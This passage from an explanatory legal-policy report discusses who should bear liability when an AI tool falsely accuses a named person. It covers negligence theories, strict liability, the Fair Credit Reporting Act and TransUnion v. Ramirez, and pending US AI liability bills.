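Others think Volokh's approach would create too much liability or too little. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida, published a proposal under which an AI company would lose Section 230's protection only if several conditions were met, including concrete harm and an unreasonable failure to act after notice. The law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, worries more about too little liability than too much. He expects a rejected job applicant to have a strong claim if they can prove that the false answer caused the rejection, but he expects someone who doesn't know which friends or colleagues saw the answer to struggle to prove any harm.

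### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Judge Learned Hand had used a related test in a 1947 case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

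B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

Suppose that opening the scanned page takes five minutes, worth $4, and that a false accusation of theft does $30,000 of harm if it spreads. If checking before publication removes a 1 in 100 chance of that harm, it is worth $300, so the blogger should check. For someone who is curious and tells nobody, the chance might be 1 in 100,000, so checking is worth only 30 cents, less than the $4 it costs. But an automatic check that costs one cent per answer would be worth running even if it caught only a tenth of the errors, because it would prevent three cents of expected harm per answer.

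These figures are invented, but they suggest a sensible division of work. People would check by hand what they publish or act on, and builders would run quick checks on everything.

The theory is harder to apply in court. Several simple steps could have prevented the Hale error, including overlapping the passages, writing a better prompt and clicking the link. Hale would need technical experts to show which would have cost the least, perhaps before he knew whom to sue. The responsible party might also be the volunteer, who can't pay. Courts could reduce the problem of proof by letting Hale recover the full amount from any party at fault and leaving those parties to divide the cost among themselves. US states already allow this in some kinds of case.

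### Strict liability, as for a defective product

Under strict liability, Hale, unlike Mark Walters in Georgia, wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that an injury may overwhelm the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. A company that sells millions of answers could do the same.

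The First Amendment is the main obstacle to strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault, a rule that courts apply to matters of public concern. Almost all states require at least negligence in other cases too, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) thinks AI output will likely get much the same protection as human writing, with the same exceptions for defamation. If he is right, calling a false sentence a defective product probably wouldn't remove the need to prove fault.

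Product liability is also less strict than it sounds. When a whole product line has a design fault, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Because all current models make errors, a company facing truly strict liability might refuse all questions about named people, including officials whose conduct the public has good reason to examine.

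### The releasing agency

The case for holding the agency responsible is strong when it exposes victims, because a search tool can't reveal a name that the agency has properly removed. The agency is usually less responsible for a false accusation. In the Hale example, the original page correctly said "Mr Hall".

Still, an agency can prevent some errors for every tool at once. It could publish the original text of emails instead of pictures of them, keep the pages of each interview together, and label unverified tips. Otherwise, thousands of builders and users would have to do this work separately, most of them with less information than the agency has.

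Making the agency pay for other people's misreadings could lead it to release fewer records, or to release them later. Taxpayers would pay the damages, so the officials who made the mistakes might not change much. In the United States, this would probably require a new statute, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many injury claims against the government, excludes libel and slander. A duty to correct files promptly and publish a list of the changed pages seems more useful. It would cost little and let builders update their copies.

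### Who would pay Robert Hale?

The table assumes that each theory applies by itself and that Hale can prove what happened.

| Theory | Who pays for the lost job? | Who pays for the blog post? | What would probably get built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User responsible | Nobody | The blogger | Many tools, with warnings but few checks |
| Provider responsible | The provider | The provider | Safer models, but bans on some searches of records |
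| Duty after a complaint | Nobody, unless the company had ignored an earlier complaint | The same | Complaint forms, filters and corrected transcripts |
| Cheapest preventer | Probably the volunteer | Probably the blogger | Cheap automatic checks, with the scanned page beside the answer |
| Strict liability | The provider or the volunteer | The provider or the volunteer | Insured commercial tools that often decline to answer |
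| Agency bears part | The agency, if its poor photocopy contributed | The same, for its share | Cleaner files, but perhaps fewer of them |

Volunteers would do best under the first theory and worst under strict liability. Jmail's original inbox ran on about $10,000 and donated labour, so one large award would have ended it, and legal fees could have ended it even if the builder won. In *Section 230* (Masnick and Beadon), a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that the main benefit of Section 230 is getting weak cases dismissed early. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick expects the ruling to make early dismissal harder.

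Broad liability could shield the powerful from scrutiny, because rich people named in the files can afford to threaten a volunteer with a lawsuit and bystanders like Hale usually can't. A narrower rule could cover only the accusations that software writes and exempt tools that just find and display the documents. Jmail's inbox could have continued under that rule, but its lists of possible crimes would have needed review.

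### What background-check companies already have to do

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 combines several of these ideas. It requires companies that compile reports about people for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This duty of care applies from the start, but it isn't strict liability, so an error doesn't by itself prove a violation.

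An employer who plans to reject an applicant because of such a report must first give the applicant a copy. If the applicant disputes something in the report, the company that produced it generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete what it can't verify. People can recover their losses from a company that was negligent. If the violation was wilful, they can get $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and possibly punitive damages. Under these rules, Hale would have seen the accusation before he lost the job.

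*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how the Act applies when a company confuses people with matching names. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, and the company warned that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Ramirez was not on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

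Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. It compared the other 6,332 alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. A false profile that no visitor has opened is much like that letter.

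Most public search tools fall outside the Act. It covers those who regularly compile information about people, for a fee or as part of a non-profit cooperative, to supply reports for such decisions. A free archive for journalists and curious readers has a different purpose, and one recruiter's unexpected use of it probably wouldn't change that, but marketing it to recruiters could. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without following the Act.

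In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against The Source for Public Data, a company that collected court and other public records and allegedly replaced the descriptions of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court held that, if the allegations were true, Section 230 didn't protect the company from an accuracy claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An LLM that summarises criminal records for employers does something very similar.

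Extending the Act to every records tool would be harder to justify. A newspaper would have to handle disputes from anyone named in its archive, including people it was investigating. The duty suits paid tools that employers or landlords use, because one false answer can deprive someone of a job or a home and the builder has income to pay for checks.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no general law on liability for what AI writes about people. As of August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. It requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent within 48 hours of notice. The act is a working example of a duty to act after a complaint, but it doesn't cover false text.

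The AI LEAD Act comes closest to the product liability theory. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would let individuals sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Businesses that deploy a system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Courts would have to decide whether connecting a rented model to police files counts as a substantial modification. If it doesn't, the volunteer in the Hale example might avoid liability, leaving the provider as the main defendant. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced.

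The Sunset Section 230 Act, introduced in December 2025, would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. As of June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's *Sunset Section 230 Act* showed no action on the bill beyond referral to a Senate committee. A House bill would end Section 230's protection at the end of 2026, and California Insider's *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* reports that it also went to committee. Repeal might change little for AI companies, since Section 230 probably doesn't cover accusations their models invent. Repeal would matter more to people who repost a false answer and to the sites that host their posts.

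Several other proposals are drafts or deal with different harms:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would repeal Section 230 and override state AI rules, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.
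- A Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes would create a duty of care for AI companies and also override state AI laws.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft released on October 7, would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
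- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that their AI policy is still unclear. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer to rely on existing liability law. Under that law, someone in Hale's position would have to sue for defamation, and there are few precedents for such a suit.
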